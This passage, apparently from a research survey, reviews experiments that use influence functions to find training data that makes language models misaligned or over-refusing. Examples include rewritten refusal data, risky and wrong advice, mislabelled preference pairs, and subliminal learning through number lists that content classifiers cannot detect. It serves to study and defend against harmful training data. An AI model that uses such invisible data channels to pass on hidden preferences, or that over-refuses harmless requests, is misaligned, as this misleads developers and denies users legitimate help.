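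Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them changed the behaviour as intended in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did. Rewriting can reverse an example's influence, while deletion can only remove it. In the three-point example from earlier, deleting the point 6 lowers the mean from 3 to 1.5, but changing it to −3 lowers the mean to 0. Penalising tokens, as IF-Guide does, has a similar advantage over ignoring them.

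The researchers repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on one test of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. The original model scored 0.792. The influence column uses the examples that most encouraged refusal, according to their influence scores.

| Change to the selected examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 |
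| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Selecting by influence clearly helped when the rewritten answers encouraged refusal. When the answers discouraged refusal, random selection did almost as much damage on this test as selecting by influence, though much less on some others.

Encouraging refusal also lowered the score on XSTest, which the researchers use to check for refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252. They interpret this as over-refusal, but the score also fell to 0.252 when the rewritten answers discouraged refusal, so something else may be involved.

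Rewriting doesn't always work either. When Rosser and Lee removed all bold formatting from the training data, the model used bold in as many answers as before. Rewriting also requires a clear idea of what a better answer would be, which is easier for refusals than for a general trait such as malice.

### When the harm is not visible in the text

If people can recognise the bad data, it is hard to improve on a content classifier. Rosser and Lee tested their methods on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked worst. Their probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations.

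| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found far more of the risky advice than random selection did, but removing the examples it chose reduced misaligned answers only slightly more than removing random ones. The judge solved the problem almost perfectly by reading the text.

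Wrong labels are harder to see. A reward model, which developers use to train language models, learns from pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people prefer. If someone marked the worse answer as better, both texts can still look normal. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried to find such pairs with influence functions. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, measured each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, and removed the most harmful training pairs.

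In Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's experiment, removing 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on a test of 1,000 pairs. Gradient similarity was about as bad as random selection at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. They suggest that curvature helps separate wrong labels from merely unusual examples. The task was artificial because, to save computation, they left out the posts that the summaries described.

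The best evidence that influence scores add something to a content classifier comes from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. This made about 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Because every training example was bad, a classifier that only separates good advice from bad couldn't help choose which ones to remove. The study removed a fifth of the data using different selection methods and trained 12 models for each method.

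| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

WildGuard's ratings were somewhat useful, but influence scores predicted the effects of the data better. In a separate test on an equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly and EK-FAC made more mistakes, yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much. How harmful a text looks is therefore different from how much it harms a model. But a reduction of 5 percentage points still leaves the model badly misaligned. If the developer could recognise the bad advice, the obvious solution would be to remove all of it.

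In subliminal learning, a model with some preference, such as a love of dogs, writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on these lists picks up the same preference. A content classifier can't filter out the lists because the numbers contain nothing for it to detect. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests influence scores on this problem, using three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and three preferred animals for each.

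The results again depended on the unit of scoring. Weckbecker and colleagues trained some models on the highest-scoring tenth of the data and others on the lowest-scoring tenth, then compared how often the models named the animal. With EK-FAC scores for individual tokens, the difference was between 25% and 130% of the full effect of subliminal training in every case. With EK-FAC scores for whole lists, there was no clear difference in three of the nine cases. Gradient similarity was less reliable, with no significant effect in more than a third of the settings tested.

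A different method usually worked better at the token level. It compares models with different preferences to find the few tokens on which their outputs would differ. It needs those models, which a developer who received the data from someone else wouldn't have.

Influence scores can detect harm that no content classifier could find, but so far they have done so only in small fine-tuning experiments, and not reliably. They also require the developer to know what to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues computed their scores on a model that had already acquired the preference, using answers that named the preferred animal. A developer who doesn't yet suspect a problem wouldn't know which answers to use.
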